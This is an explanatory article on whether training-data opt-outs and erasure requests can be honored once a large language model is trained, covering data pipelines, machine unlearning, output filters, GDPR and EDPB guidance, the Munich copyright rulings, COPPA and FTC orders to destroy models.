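# Whether training-data opt-outs can be honored for large language models

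## What a training-data opt-out can ask for

A training-data opt-out is a person's instruction to a company not to use that person's data to train an AI model. Several AI companies offer one as a switch in the account settings. An erasure request is a legal demand that an organization delete personal data it already holds, meaning information that relates to an identified or identifiable person. Both ideas suit databases, where an engineer can find and delete the rows that contain a person's data. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, instead consists of billions of numbers called weights, which are set during training on an enormous amount of text. No weight belongs to any one person, so people dispute what a request can achieve after training.

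Suppose a ten-year-old has 40 chats with an AI company's chatbot on a parent's account, and the account's settings allow training. A school newsletter also runs an item about the child, and three websites republish it. The company trains a model on the chats and the web pages. Three months after training ends, the parent finds out and asks the company to remove everything about the child.

### From a chat or a web page to the weights

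OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists the company's sources: public web pages, material from partner companies, and information that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Its *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* adds synthetic data, which is text generated by software. The newsletter item arrives through a web crawl, in which a program downloads pages in bulk, while the chats come from the company's own logs. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, Anthropic de-links chats from the user's ID before using them and filters or obfuscates sensitive data. A name that the child typed into the chat stays unless the filter catches it, and de-linking makes the chat harder for the company to find when the parent writes.

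Commercial developers publish little about the next steps, but the Allen Institute for AI released the data and intermediate stages of its Olmo 3 models. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) gives figures for these steps. The team started with 252.6 billion documents from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Filters for spam, adult content, length, repetition and language cut these to 38.8 billion, and removing duplicates left 9.7 billion. Where near-identical pages appeared on several domains, the team kept the one with the latest crawl date, so the three copies of the newsletter item would normally be reduced to one. If the developer blocks only that copy before removing duplicates, the next most recent copy will be kept and the item will still reach the model. The team then repeated the web pages that scored highest for quality, up to seven times each.

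Software next cuts the text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and replaces each with a number. In pretraining, the longest stage, the model receives a run of tokens and outputs a probability for every possible next token. The loss measures how far these predictions fell short of the real text. For a text of tokens x₁, …, xₙ and weights θ it is

L(θ) = −Σₜ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ)

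A token that the model gave a probability of 0.01 adds about 4.6 to the loss, and a token at 0.5 adds about 0.7. After each batch of texts, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. In its simplest form, the step is θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where η is a small step size. If the newsletter item is in the batch, it contributes to the shift along with the other texts, and the next shift starts from the resulting weights. Training programs do not normally record the item's share separately, but they do save checkpoints, which are copies of all the weights at a given moment.

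After pretraining, the model is trained further in shorter stages on smaller, selected datasets. This further training is called fine-tuning, and the child's chats would most likely enter here. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* says that ChatGPT improves through further training on conversations, when users allow it. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts the smaller Olmo 3 model at 5.93 trillion tokens of pretraining and 45 billion tokens of post-training, the stage that includes fine-tuning. If the 40 chats came to 20,000 tokens, they would be roughly one part in two million of a post-training set that size. A newsletter item of 300 tokens would be roughly one part in 20 billion of the pretraining text. A checkpoint saved between the two stages would show any effect of the newsletter but no effect of the chats.

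To deploy a model, the developer puts its final weights on servers as part of a product that also has filters, saved chats and often a search function. Ordinary use of the product doesn't change the weights, though new chats may be used in later training.

### Where copies and derivatives arise

By the time the parent writes, the child's words exist in many places besides the weights. In *Faults and Pitfalls in Implementing the Right to be Forgotten*, Sun, Guggenberger and Shastri (2026) list caches, logs, backups and outside processors among the places a deletion has to reach, and note that Google Cloud guarantees erasure of all copies only within 180 days of a request. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, a deleted chat disappears from the account immediately and is scheduled for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless OpenAI has already de-identified it and unlinked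 it from the account, or has to keep it longer for security or legal reasons. Files the user saved separately remain after the chat is deleted.

Courts can also require companies to keep copies of data. In a lawsuit by The New York Times, a court ordered OpenAI to keep consumer chats even if users had deleted them. That obligation ended on September 26, 2025, but OpenAI said in an October update to *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025) that it would keep storing limited user data from April to September of that year.

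The newsletter item spreads further than the chats because developers share web datasets. *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems* (2025) examines CommonPool, a widely used dataset released as a list of web addresses. Everyone who downloads it crawls the pages again and gets a separate copy. Personal data in such a dataset can end up in hundreds or thousands of models, and the paper calls it untenable to expect a person to file a request about each one.

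*Models in the dark* (Grasshoff, Hansen and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for models that other organizations derive from a published one, often without the original developer's knowledge. Each may carry over personal data from the original, and Meta's Llama models alone have passed one billion downloads. Personal data can also spread less visibly, through synthetic data. The second training stage of Olmo 3 included reasoning text from Google's Gemini and other models, as well as 5.9 billion tokens of question-and-answer text that the team generated from Reddit posts. If a model's output about the child enters another developer's training set this way, that developer may have trained on information from the chats and the newsletter without holding either.

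### Five demands

"Remove everything about the child" could mean any of five things. They act on different objects, and some look only forward.

1. Do not collect the data. This demand is prospective. A website can make it by posting instructions to crawlers in a file called robots.txt, which Ettinger and colleagues say their own crawler for academic PDFs obeyed. The parent controls none of the three websites, and the company has already collected the chats.

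2. Do not use the data in future training. This too is prospective, even where the data is already in storage, and it is what the account switches offer. In Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, the company undertakes to leave both new and previously stored chats out of future training runs, but the data stays in training that has already started and in models already trained. LinkedIn's notice, which Windows Latest (2025) quotes, is blunter: "Opting out does not affect training that has already taken place." Such a switch covers the chats and has no bearing on the newsletter.

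3. Delete the stored record. This is retroactive as regards the record. As *Descent-to-Delete* (2020) explains, deletion from a database may keep the data out of future models but leaves its influence on existing ones. The company must also find the record first. Anthropic does not link personal data in its web training material to specific individuals and acknowledges that this limits its ability to find one person's data on request. Sun and colleagues give the case of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company that could not pick out all the photographs of a given person because it had never tagged them; several regulators fined it in 2022.

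4. Remove the data's influence from existing weights. This is retroactive in the full sense, since it asks for a model as it would have been without the child's data.

5. Stop the model from outputting the data. This applies to a model that already exists but changes only what it produces from now on. Anthropic invites people to report a response that contains their personal data, with the prompt and a screenshot if possible, and considers each case under local law.

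The parent can make all five demands at once, and the company can meet some without meeting the others. If the company truthfully replies "we have deleted your data," it may mean only the stored record.

### What counts as removal from the weights

Researchers use retraining as the standard for whether the influence of records has been removed. Let D be the whole training set. The forget set F contains the records to remove, here the 40 chats and the newsletter copies, and the retain set R contains the rest. If A is the training procedure, then A(D) is the company's model and A(R) is the retrained reference, the model the same procedure would have produced without F.

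One cannot simply require that the corrected model match the retrained reference number for number. Training starts from random weights and takes the texts in random order, so two runs on the same data give different models. Ginart, Guan and colleagues (2019), in *Making AI Forget You*, who took up the problem after one of them received notice that participants in UK Biobank, a medical research database, had withdrawn their data, solved this by comparing probabilities. An unlearning procedure U takes the trained model and the forget set and returns a new model. It is exact if, for every set S of possible weights,

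Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] = Pr[A(R) ∈ S]

where the probabilities run over all the random choices in training and unlearning. Exact unlearning thus makes every possible outcome as likely as it would be under retraining. Retraining from scratch meets the definition trivially, and so would any faster procedure with the same distribution of results. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, stress that agreement on a finite list of test prompts does not meet it.

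Approximate unlearning is a cheaper change to the weights that aims to come close. Ginart and colleagues suggested bounding the distance between the two distributions, and a common form of the bound comes from differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much any one record can change the outcome of training:

Pr[U(A(D), F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[A(R) ∈ S] + δ

together with the same inequality with the two probabilities exchanged. With ε and δ both at zero this is exact unlearning again; with ε at 0.1 and δ at zero, no outcome may become more than about 11 percent likelier or less likely by the same factor. Many methods for language models come without any such bound. Liu (2024), in *Machine Unlearning in 2024*, calls them empirical unlearning: the developer takes some further training steps and checks whether the model now behaves as a retrained one plausibly would.

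Suppression stops a model or product from outputting information but doesn't remove that information from the weights. The simplest example is an output filter. *SoK* (2025), a survey of unlearning for language models, also describes methods that act on the user's input or the model's internal calculations. Some suppression methods retrain the model slightly to steer it away from a subject, so a change in the weights doesn't prove that the information was removed.

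Removing data from the training set also doesn't guarantee that the model will never output it. Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*, point out that a model retrained without a certain phone number may still produce it, because the model has learned the format of phone numbers from other examples. In the child's case, a classmate's family may have blogged about the same school event. Unless someone adds that post to the forget set, the facts remain in the training data even after a perfect retraining.

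### The argument that opt-outs cannot be honored

The pessimistic argument is that a company cannot honor a request to remove a person's data from an existing model. It has five premises.

1. The weights retain the person's data. OpenAI denies this in general terms, stating that its models "do not store or retain copies of the data they are trained on." The European Data Protection Board, in an opinion that Grasshoff and colleagues quote, holds that personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters.

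2. The law requires the data's removal from the weights. The main candidates are the right to erasure in the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and, for a child's chats, the Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) in the United States. Bogen and colleagues note that machine learning researchers often read the European right as reaching trained models and that lawyers still debate the point.

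3. Only retraining removes it. Ginart and colleagues took this view of many standard models in 2019.

4. Retraining for each request is unaffordable. The larger Olmo 3 model took about 56 days on 1,024 processors, which Ettinger and colleagues price at $2.75 million, and thousands of people might ask.

5. Nobody outside the company could check a cheaper method. This premise is aimed at those who reject the third. Liu reports a theoretical result that different datasets can lead to identical weights, so the weights alone may not prove that a record is gone. The parent would have to rely on the company's word, and that has failed even for ordinary databases: of 205 European enforcement decisions on erasure that Sun and colleagues studied, 17 concerned organizations that had confirmed a deletion and done nothing.

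## What European law expects once a model is trained

If the child's family lives in the European Union, the parent can rely on the GDPR, which also binds companies outside the EU that offer services to people there. Article 21 gives people a right to object to certain uses of their personal data, and Article 17 gives them a right to erasure. The EU adopted both in 2016, before ChatGPT existed, and neither mentions a model's weights. The second premise of the pessimistic argument is that the law requires removal from the weights. Whether it does depends on how regulators and courts apply these articles.

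### The right to object and the right to erasure

A company may use personal data only if it has one of the six legal bases in Article 6. Consent is the most familiar, but a company that scrapes the web has no contact with most of the people whose data it collects. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national data protection authorities, discusses this problem in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026). It thinks consent will rarely be available for scraped data and notes that private developers often rely on legitimate interest instead.

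That basis has three conditions. The company must pursue a lawful, clearly stated and present interest, such as building a conversational assistant. It must need the personal data for this purpose and have no equally effective, less intrusive alternative. The interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh the company's interest, and Article 6 mentions children in particular.

The company does this weighing itself, before training and for millions of people at once. Article 21 lets one person object and have the weighing redone for their own case. The person must give grounds relating to their particular situation. The parent, for example, could cite the child's age and how private the chats are. The company must then stop using the data unless it can demonstrate compelling legitimate grounds that override the person's interests, or needs the data for legal claims. The right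 does not apply where the company relies on consent, which the person can withdraw, or on a contract. Because developers often rely on legitimate interest, the right to object is the GDPR's closest equivalent to a training opt-out.

Article 17 also requires the company to erase a person's data after a successful objection. The same duty applies if the company no longer needs the data, if the person withdraws consent and no other legal basis remains, if the company used the data unlawfully, if another law requires deletion, or if an online service collected the data from a child on the basis of consent. The company normally has one month to respond and can extend this by two months for complex requests.

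Article 17 has exceptions for freedom of expression and information, duties under EU or national law, public health, legal claims, and archiving, research or statistics that erasure would seriously impair. The school might invoke freedom of expression for its newsletter even if the AI company could not do so for its training set.

The EDPB points out that a company that cannot tell whose data it holds need not gather more information just to answer requests. It may decline to erase data until the person supplies details that identify it, so it would help for the parent to send the addresses of all three web pages along with the child's name. Article 19 also requires a company to notify everyone who received the data from it of an erasure, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort. If weights count as personal data, the company would in principle have to notify every organization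 that downloaded the model.

### Whether the weights contain personal data

Both rights cover only personal data. The company could therefore reply that it has deleted the chats and the web page from its datasets, and that the model is not personal data, so nothing remains to erase. European authorities have disagreed about whether a model is personal data.

The data protection authority of Hamburg argued in a discussion paper of July 2024 that a model's weights record statistical relations between tokens and hold no statements about anyone. On this view, a model that produces a correct sentence about a person has computed a likely continuation, not looked up a record. The authority knew that attacks can recover training text but thought they could take more effort than the law treats as reasonable. It concluded that storing a model is not processing of personal data. Under this reading,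 a person could direct an erasure request at the training set or at a product's inputs and outputs, but not at the model. Unlawful training also would not make later use of the model unlawful.

In September 2024 the Irish data protection authority asked the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) whether a finished model always falls outside the definition of personal data. The board said no in *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), and told national authorities to judge each model separately. A model counts as anonymous only if the likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set and the likelihood that queries would produce such data, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data. They also examine the developer's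 documentation.

Whether a model is anonymous also determines how much unlawful training matters later. If a developer trained a model unlawfully but can show that it is anonymous, the EDPB considers that the GDPR doesn't apply to the model's operation, so the original breach doesn't affect that operation. Hamburg reached a similar conclusion, but it assumed that models are anonymous, while the EDPB requires the developer to prove it. If personal data remain in the model, authorities must assess case by case how far the breach affects its use. If another company deploys such a model, authorities should consider whether that company checked how the developer obtained the data.

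The board addressed anonymity again in July 2026 in a second draft, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026). The draft covers data in general but includes AI models among the things that can reveal personal data when someone prompts them with additional information. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organization and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use to identify people. Those who might identify a person can include neighbors, colleagues and investigative journalists. Someone who knows the child's name and school could put both into a prompt, but a stranger could not. Identification also becomes more likely as techniques improve, and the EDPB expects AI agents to make those techniques cheaper. A model that passed the test at release could fail it two years later even if its weights had not changed.

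The most useful part of the draft for language models is a method for deciding whether an inference about a person comes from that person's data. Let D be the original dataset and D′ a copy without any data relating to the person. If the same process, applied to D and to D′, gives results that support the inference equally well, the inference comes from information about the population at large. If only the result from D supports it, that result relates to the person. When the process is model training, the result from D′ is a retrained reference, so the method makes the same comparison that unlearning researchers use.

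D′ would also leave out the blog post by the classmate's family, which the forget set does not contain. Running the comparison on a large model would cost as much as the retraining that the company wants to avoid. The EDPB would prefer that the organization trace how the inference arises, and it suggests the comparison where tracing is impossible. If the organization can do neither, it may try to show that general knowledge would have been enough. The chatbot's maker could show this for the statement that ten-year-olds at the school learn to swim, but hardly for the child's name and swimming time.

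Under the draft, one successful identification is enough to defeat a dataset's claim to anonymity, if whoever makes it can be sufficiently confident that it is correct. A dataset that mixes anonymous and personal data falls under the GDPR as a whole unless the holder treats the parts separately. Nobody can separate a model's weights in this way, so the whole model could fall under the regulation if someone can reliably extract even one person's data. For the parent's erasure request to apply to the weights, there must also be a finding that the model contains data about this child.

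#### The Munich rulings on memorized songs

The strongest judicial support for the view that weights can contain copies comes from copyright law. GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI over nine song lyrics. On November 11, 2025, Munich Regional Court I decided largely for GEMA. CMS's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* summarizes the judgment as holding that copyright law permits neither storing protected lyrics in a model's parameters nor reproducing them in its output. The court compared lyrics in the training data with ChatGPT's answers and, according to PwC's *LG München*, found the texts too long and complex to match by chance. It concluded that the models contained the lyrics in a reproducible form.

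The same court applied this reasoning to the music generator Suno on July 31, 2026. Suno argued that its weights held only learned mathematical patterns, much as OpenAI says its models keep no copies. Morrison Foerster's *Munich Regional Court Finds Unlicensed AI Music Training Infringing* reports that the court rejected this argument because GEMA's prompts gave the lyrics, the title and a style instruction, but nothing about melody, harmony or rhythm, and the outputs still contained recognizable parts of the songs. GEMA had entered each prompt between four and 176 times. The judges considered it enough that the parameters fix a work in a form that technical means can make perceptible. The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that they likened this to a compressed image or music file, directly contradicting a British court's ruling in a case brought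 by the picture agency Getty.

Neither Munich judgment is final. OpenAI has appealed to the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*, and the music site laut.de still described the appeal as pending in *KI-Urteil* (2026) on the day of the Suno ruling. The EU's Court of Justice may settle part of the question in *Like Company v Google*, a Hungarian case about press articles in chatbot answers. Its Advocate General, who advises the judges, gave an opinion on November 3, 2026. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Lawsuit on unauthorised use of press publications in AI chatbot outputs*, the opinion found that a chatbot may infringe publishers' rights when it reuses their articles in real time. That finding concerns text the chatbot retrieves while answering, not text in the model's weights.

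The Munich rulings concern copyright, so they do not bind anyone deciding what counts as personal data. They do undermine the claim that weights by their nature cannot contain a particular text. But their method has limits in the child's case. If the chatbot reproduced all 300 tokens of the newsletter item, chance would be as implausible an explanation as it was for the lyrics. A correct birthday or street name is short enough to guess, so the EDPB's comparison with a model trained without the child's data would be more informative.

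The EDPB has the better case on the general question. Hamburg correctly describes how weights work, but the legal test concerns what someone can obtain from them, and researchers have repeatedly obtained verbatim training text from language models. The same test counts against the opposite claim that every text in the training set remains in the model as personal data. The chats and the newsletter need separate answers, which may differ for each model a company trains.

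### What the July 2026 drafts say about deletion

Neither draft contains a general duty to remove a person's data from a trained model. The EDPB says its anonymisation draft gives no guidance on provisions that require erasing original data. The scraping draft covers personal data that private organizations collect from outside sources, so it applies to the newsletter item but not to the chats. Its only general statement about removal is that, in the current state of the art, personal data "cannot be easily deleted from a model" after training.

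That sentence appears in a list of consequences for the people concerned, which a developer must weigh when it relies on legitimate interest. The EDPB adds that the greater the impact on them, the less likely it is that the developer can use this basis. The difficulty of deletion therefore calls for more care before training and does not excuse a developer that receives an erasure request.

The board goes further for special categories of data, which include health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. Article 9 prohibits their use unless a specific exception applies. Scrapers inevitably pick up some of this data, as they would if the newsletter item mentioned that the child has diabetes. The draft would relax the prohibition for such incidental data if the developer takes the measures listed in the table, beside those for scraped personal data generally.

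| Stage | Scraped personal data generally | Special categories collected incidentally |
|---|---|---|
| Before collection | Set precise criteria; leave out sites that clearly oppose scraping and types of site that typically hold data about minors | The same kinds of exclusion, with filters against special-category data |
| After collection | Filter out items with a recognizable format, such as phone numbers; anonymize or pseudonymize where feasible | Delete from the datasets on discovery, and on a person's request if it plausibly shows that the data belong to a special category |
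| During development | Possible measures against memorization, such as removing duplicates | Prevent extraction, test resistance to attacks and filter outputs |
| After development | No specific measure | Monitor outputs; strengthen filters or restrict prompts if the data appear; consider unlearning in the longer term |

In the last row, the board accepts suppression for now. It treats unlearning as something that may become available as technology improves, and says that an algorithm able to guarantee deletion could become an alternative to output filters or retraining. It does not name any current method that can do this. It also does not say that an output filter satisfies an ordinary erasure request under Article 17. A company that cites the draft to support that claim would be extending a rule about special categories to all personal data.

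Before collecting data, developers *should* exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping, for example through a robots.txt file or a CAPTCHA, a test meant to admit only humans. The absence of a robots.txt file does not amount to consent. The opt-outs for individuals are weaker, as the EDPB lists them among measures that a developer *may* adopt to tip the balance of interests in its favor. One is a "discretionary and prior right to object", which apparently means that people could object before training without giving reasons related to their particular situation. Another is an opt-out list on which people identify themselves on particular websites, even before the developer collects anything.

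These individual measures are optional, but a developer may find it hard to do without them. If people's interests outweigh the developer's and it has not taken sufficient measures, it cannot rely on legitimate interest, and it rarely has another legal basis for using scraped data. In the board's example of a text generator that would generally pass, the developer uses only freely accessible material that people have clearly made public themselves, limits memorization, restricts problematic outputs and helps people exercise their rights. The newsletter item would not fit this example well, because the school, not the child, published it.

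Both texts are still drafts. Comments closed on October 30, 2026, according to Hunton's *EDPB adopts guidelines on anonymous data, web scraping and blockchain* (2026), and in mid-November the EDPB's consultation page for the scraping guidelines had only version 1.

### Output filters and search de-listing

The EDPB bases its leniency about special categories of data on a comparison with search engines. In *GC and Others*, decided in 2019, the Court of Justice held that the prohibition on processing such data binds a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". Because a search engine cannot check the whole web in advance, its duty begins when a person asks it to remove links from the results for their name. The EDPB thinks the same reasoning can apply to scraping for AI where the circumstances are similar, but warns against treating it as a general exemption.

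One can object that the two cases differ. When a search engine removes a link from the results for the child's name, it undoes its own part in the intrusion, which was to provide an easy route from the name to the page. The page belongs to someone else, and if the school later takes it down, the search engine will drop it after the next crawl. An output filter does not change the model. Any personal data in the weights remain there even after all three websites have deleted the item, and a user can still obtain them by finding a wording that the filter misses. If the developer has published the weights, others can run the model without the filter.

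The best reply is that de-listing doesn't erase anything either. The search engine may keep the page in its index and show it for other queries, and the law accepts this because the harm comes mainly from others being able to find the information. The EDPB's test for anonymity also depends on what people are reasonably likely to obtain. If a company keeps the weights on its own servers and its filter withstands determined attempts to bypass it, the child gets roughly the protection that de-listing would provide. Requiring the company to erase the sentence from the model as well could mean destroying a model that millions of people use, even though nobody can extract the sentence.

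This reply works for a hosted model to the extent that the filter works. It fails for downloadable weights, because the developer no longer controls access to them. Even for a hosted model, it supports filtering as a way to limit harm but doesn't settle whether filtering counts as erasure. Article 17 requires the company to erase personal data, and if the weights still contain the data, blocking their output does not erase them. The Munich court took a similarly practical approach in the OpenAI case. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* reports that the court accepted that training data is hard to remove but still made the provider responsible for preventing further infringements, whether through filters, licences or retraining later versions.

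### Enforcement and pending amendments

Regulators have found many failures in how organizations erase personal data, even without examining model weights. In February 2026 the EDPB published the results of a joint action in which 32 authorities examined how 764 organizations handle erasure requests. Nine authorities opened or continued formal investigations, and the other 23 gathered facts. The authorities identified seven recurring problems, including missing internal procedures, poor information for people requesting erasure, uncertainty about how long to keep data, and difficulty deleting data from backups. Some organizations used ineffective anonymization instead of deletion. An AI company would repeat that mistake on a larger scale if it deleted the chats it trained on and declared its model anonymous without testing whether anyone could extract them from the model.

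Much of the supervision of AI developers takes place in Ireland, where many large technology companies have their European headquarters. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (September 2026) describes a voluntary process, separate from formal inquiries, in which the Irish authority comments on products before companies start processing the data. The process covered about 180 AI products and services between 2021 and 2025, according to Linkomies in *Ireland DPC prioritises AI and prepares to issue a report*. In March 2025, LinkedIn told the authority that it intended to train on its European members' data. LexisNexis' *Irish DPC prompts LinkedIn to narrow and justify GDPR legitimate interests* (2025) lists the changes that followed: a narrower plan, clearer information, safeguards for minors and an opt-out. The authority stressed that it had not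 approved the training. This kind of supervision can improve the choices people have before training, but it does little for people whose data are already in a model.

In August 2024 the Irish authority also asked the High Court to stop X from using its users' public posts to train the chatbot Grok, the first time it had used this power. X undertook to suspend the processing of specified data and later made the commitment permanent, according to William Fry's *Firm but fair DPC publishes 2024 annual report*. The undertaking concerned the posts, and the case ended without an order about Grok's weights.

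Italy's data protection authority took the most prominent action against a developer. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros, partly because the company had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. It also ordered a public campaign to explain, among other things, how people can object to training. It did not require OpenAI to delete or retrain a model. An Italian court has since annulled the fine.

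Under the GDPR, European data protection authorities can order the erasure of data or ban its processing. The European Data Protection Board noted in its 2024 opinion that they may also order the erasure of an unlawfully developed model where this is proportionate. An authority would first have to show what the model contains, and would have to justify erasing it rather than taking a milder measure.

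In November 2025 the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. One amendment would add to the definition of personal data that information is not personal for an organization with no reasonable means of identifying the person, which could help companies that deploy models built by others. Another would confirm legitimate interest as a possible legal basis for developing AI and give people an unconditional right to object, so the parent would no longer have to argue from the child's situation. A third would require developers to remove special-category data they find in their datasets or models or, if removal took disproportionate effort, to prevent the data from reaching outputs or third parties.

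The third amendment would give suppression a firm legal basis for the data that the GDPR otherwise protects most strictly. The EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, urged legislators in a joint opinion in February 2026 not to adopt the new definition of personal data. Until the European Parliament and the member states' governments agree on a text, the Commission's proposal has no legal force and the parent's request falls under Articles 17 and 21 as they stand.

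## What children's privacy law and United States deletion rights expect

The United States has no federal law that gives everyone a right to erasure, so the parent's rights depend on the child's age and the state where the family lives. COPPA, the children's privacy law Congress passed in 1998, covers children under 13, including the ten-year-old. Many states also have general privacy statutes, and California's explicitly mentions AI systems.

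### A parent's rights under COPPA

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, enforces COPPA through a rule. The latest version, *Children's Online Privacy Protection Rule* (2025), applies to a company that directs its service to children under 13 or has actual knowledge that it is collecting personal information from a child under 13. The company must notify the parent and obtain verifiable parental consent before it collects, uses or discloses the child's information. The consent method must be reasonably likely, given current technology, to establish that the person consenting is the child's parent. For example, a company can ask for a card payment that triggers a notice to the account holder, or compare the parent's face with an identity document.

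Under COPPA, a parent who has consented can later review what the company collected, have it deleted, and refuse any further use. Refusing further use is the closest thing in COPPA to a training opt-out, and it should keep stored chats out of the next training run. Unlike someone objecting under Article 21 of the GDPR, the parent does not have to give reasons.

COPPA applies only to information that a company collects online from a child. The school wrote the newsletter item, so a scraped copy falls outside the law however much it reveals. Parents cannot sue under COPPA and depend on the FTC or a state attorney general to act. *FTC's COPPA Rule changes include AI training consent requirement* (Kessler and Ross, 2025) puts the fine at $53,088 per violation.

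### When a company knows that a user is a child

A service aimed mainly at children must treat every visitor as a child. A "mixed audience" service, which targets children but not as its main audience, may ask visitors their age and apply COPPA only to those who give an age under 13. A general-audience service has duties only towards users it actually knows are children, and in any part of the service directed to children. To decide whether a service is directed to children, the FTC looks at its marketing, reviews and actual audience, among other things, and does not count a service as child-directed merely because its content is suitable for children. Most general-purpose chatbots probably count as general-audience services.

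Because people can lie about their age, some commenters wanted the FTC to require mixed-audience services to verify the ages that visitors give, but the agency said it lacked the evidence to weigh the costs and benefits. A company takes a greater risk if it learns that a user is a child and does nothing. The law firm Davis Polk cites the game developer Cognosphere, which agreed in January 2025 to pay $20 million over allegations that included failing to act after learning that specific users were children.

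The ten-year-old did not lie about their age, because the parent opened the account and it holds the parent's date of birth. The chats may still reveal that a child is typing, through homework questions or a sentence such as "I'm ten," and software can look for such clues. Shepardson (2026) reports in *US judge signals rejection of part of TikTok privacy settlement* that TikTok's US joint venture told a court its systems identify children under 13 who misstate their age. It is less clear that a company has actual knowledge when no employee has read the child's sentence. FTC staff guidance gives clearer examples, such as a responsible employee seeing a child's post that states an age, or a concerned parent alerting the company.

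This standard gives companies a reason not to check whether their users are children. The FTC weakened that reason in February 2026 with a policy on age verification. According to Davis Polk, the agency will not take action against a general or mixed-audience service for collecting children's data without parental consent if the service uses the data only to verify age, deletes it afterwards and meets several other conditions. A service that trained a language model on that data could not rely on the policy.

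A company that knows a child uses an account must still work out which chats are the child's. A parent can point to, say, 40 conversations in the account history, but if the company has already de-linked its training copies from the account, it may have to search for them by their wording. A homework question about volcanoes could have come from thousands of users.

### AI training in the 2025 amendments

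The FTC approved the amendments unanimously in January 2025 and gave companies until April 22, 2026 to comply in full. The amendments require separate parental consent before a company discloses a child's information to a third party, unless the disclosure is integral to the service. In its commentary, the FTC said that disclosures "to train or otherwise develop artificial intelligence technologies" are not integral.

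Suppose a toy company sells a talking bear and sends children's questions to an AI developer, whose model writes the replies. The bear cannot answer without this disclosure, so the parent's ordinary consent is enough. If the developer also wants to train its own models on the questions, the toy company needs the parent's separate consent and may not switch off the bear if the parent refuses. The notice must identify the developer and explain the purpose. The rule defines disclosure as the release of information in identifiable form, so the toy company might avoid the requirement by removing names and other identifiers first.

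The rules differ when an AI company trains on chats that children typed into its own chatbot, because nothing goes to a third party. The company still needs verifiable consent, but it can ask for permission to collect and use the chats in one step. The Interactive Advertising Bureau, a trade association, had asked whether keeping children's data to improve a product would be a forbidden "secondary purpose." The FTC dropped that phrase from the final rule and explained that a company may collect data for several purposes, including improving its service, if its online notice lists each purpose, the business need for keeping the data and a timeframe for deleting it.

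COPPA forbids a company to collect more from a child than an activity reasonably requires, and the FTC holds that parental consent cannot override this limit. But a chatbot has to receive a child's question to answer it, so the company collects nothing extra by training on the question later, even if the conversation didn't require training. Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, asked for guidance that most or all children's data used for machine learning should be de-identified and aggregated. The FTC left that part of the rule unchanged.

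The distinction between the two cases depends on whether the data passes between companies, not on the risk to the child. A model can reproduce a child's words whether its developer collected them directly or received them from a toy company. The distinction makes it easier for a developer with its own popular chatbot to get children's data than for one that has to obtain it from others.

#### Retention limits and the weights

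A company may keep a child's information only as long as reasonably necessary for the purposes it has disclosed, and never indefinitely. Game companies and others asked for exceptions, such as to preserve players' scores. The FTC refused but accepted that a company could keep the information for a fixed period after the child last used the service. Andrew Ferguson, who soon became the agency's chair, voted for the amendments but disagreed with the ban on indefinite retention, according to Bloomberg Government's *FTC Finalizes Children's Privacy Rule Minimizing Data Collection*.

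If weights can retain a child's information, a developer that keeps a model forever may be breaking this ban. Kessler and Ross point out that the FTC did not explain how the disposal requirement applies to training data, or what a company must do if a parent withdraws consent once the data is "already in the AI algorithm." It also did not explain whether the consent requirement covers AI training on data that companies collected before the amendments took effect.

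An older part of the rule defines deletion as removing personal information so that it is not maintained in retrievable form and cannot be retrieved in the normal course of business. Both conditions hold if nobody can get the chats out of the model, and neither holds if an ordinary question brings up the child's name and street. An output filter may prevent retrieval in the normal course of business, but if the text would reappear with the filter switched off, the model arguably still maintains it in retrievable form. On a strict reading, then, COPPA would require a change to the weights if someone can extract a child's information from them, but not otherwise. Neither the FTC nor a court appears to have applied the definition to a language model.

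### Orders to destroy models

The FTC has made companies destroy trained models as a remedy for unlawful conduct, not in response to a parent's request. Everalbum ran a photo storage app called Ever and used its customers' photos to develop facial recognition technology. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users about facial recognition and had kept the photos of people who deactivated their accounts. The final order, issued in May 2021, required Everalbum to delete those photos, the numerical face descriptions made without users' express consent, and any models or algorithms developed even partly with biometric information from the app's users.

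The FTC first used this remedy in a COPPA case in March 2022. WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, and its subsidiary Kurbo offered a weight-loss app to children as young as eight. According to the complaint, hundreds of users signed up as 13 or older, later changed their birth dates to show they were younger, and kept their access. The companies paid $1.5 million and agreed to delete the data they collected unlawfully, along with any models or algorithms built in whole or in part with children's data from the app.

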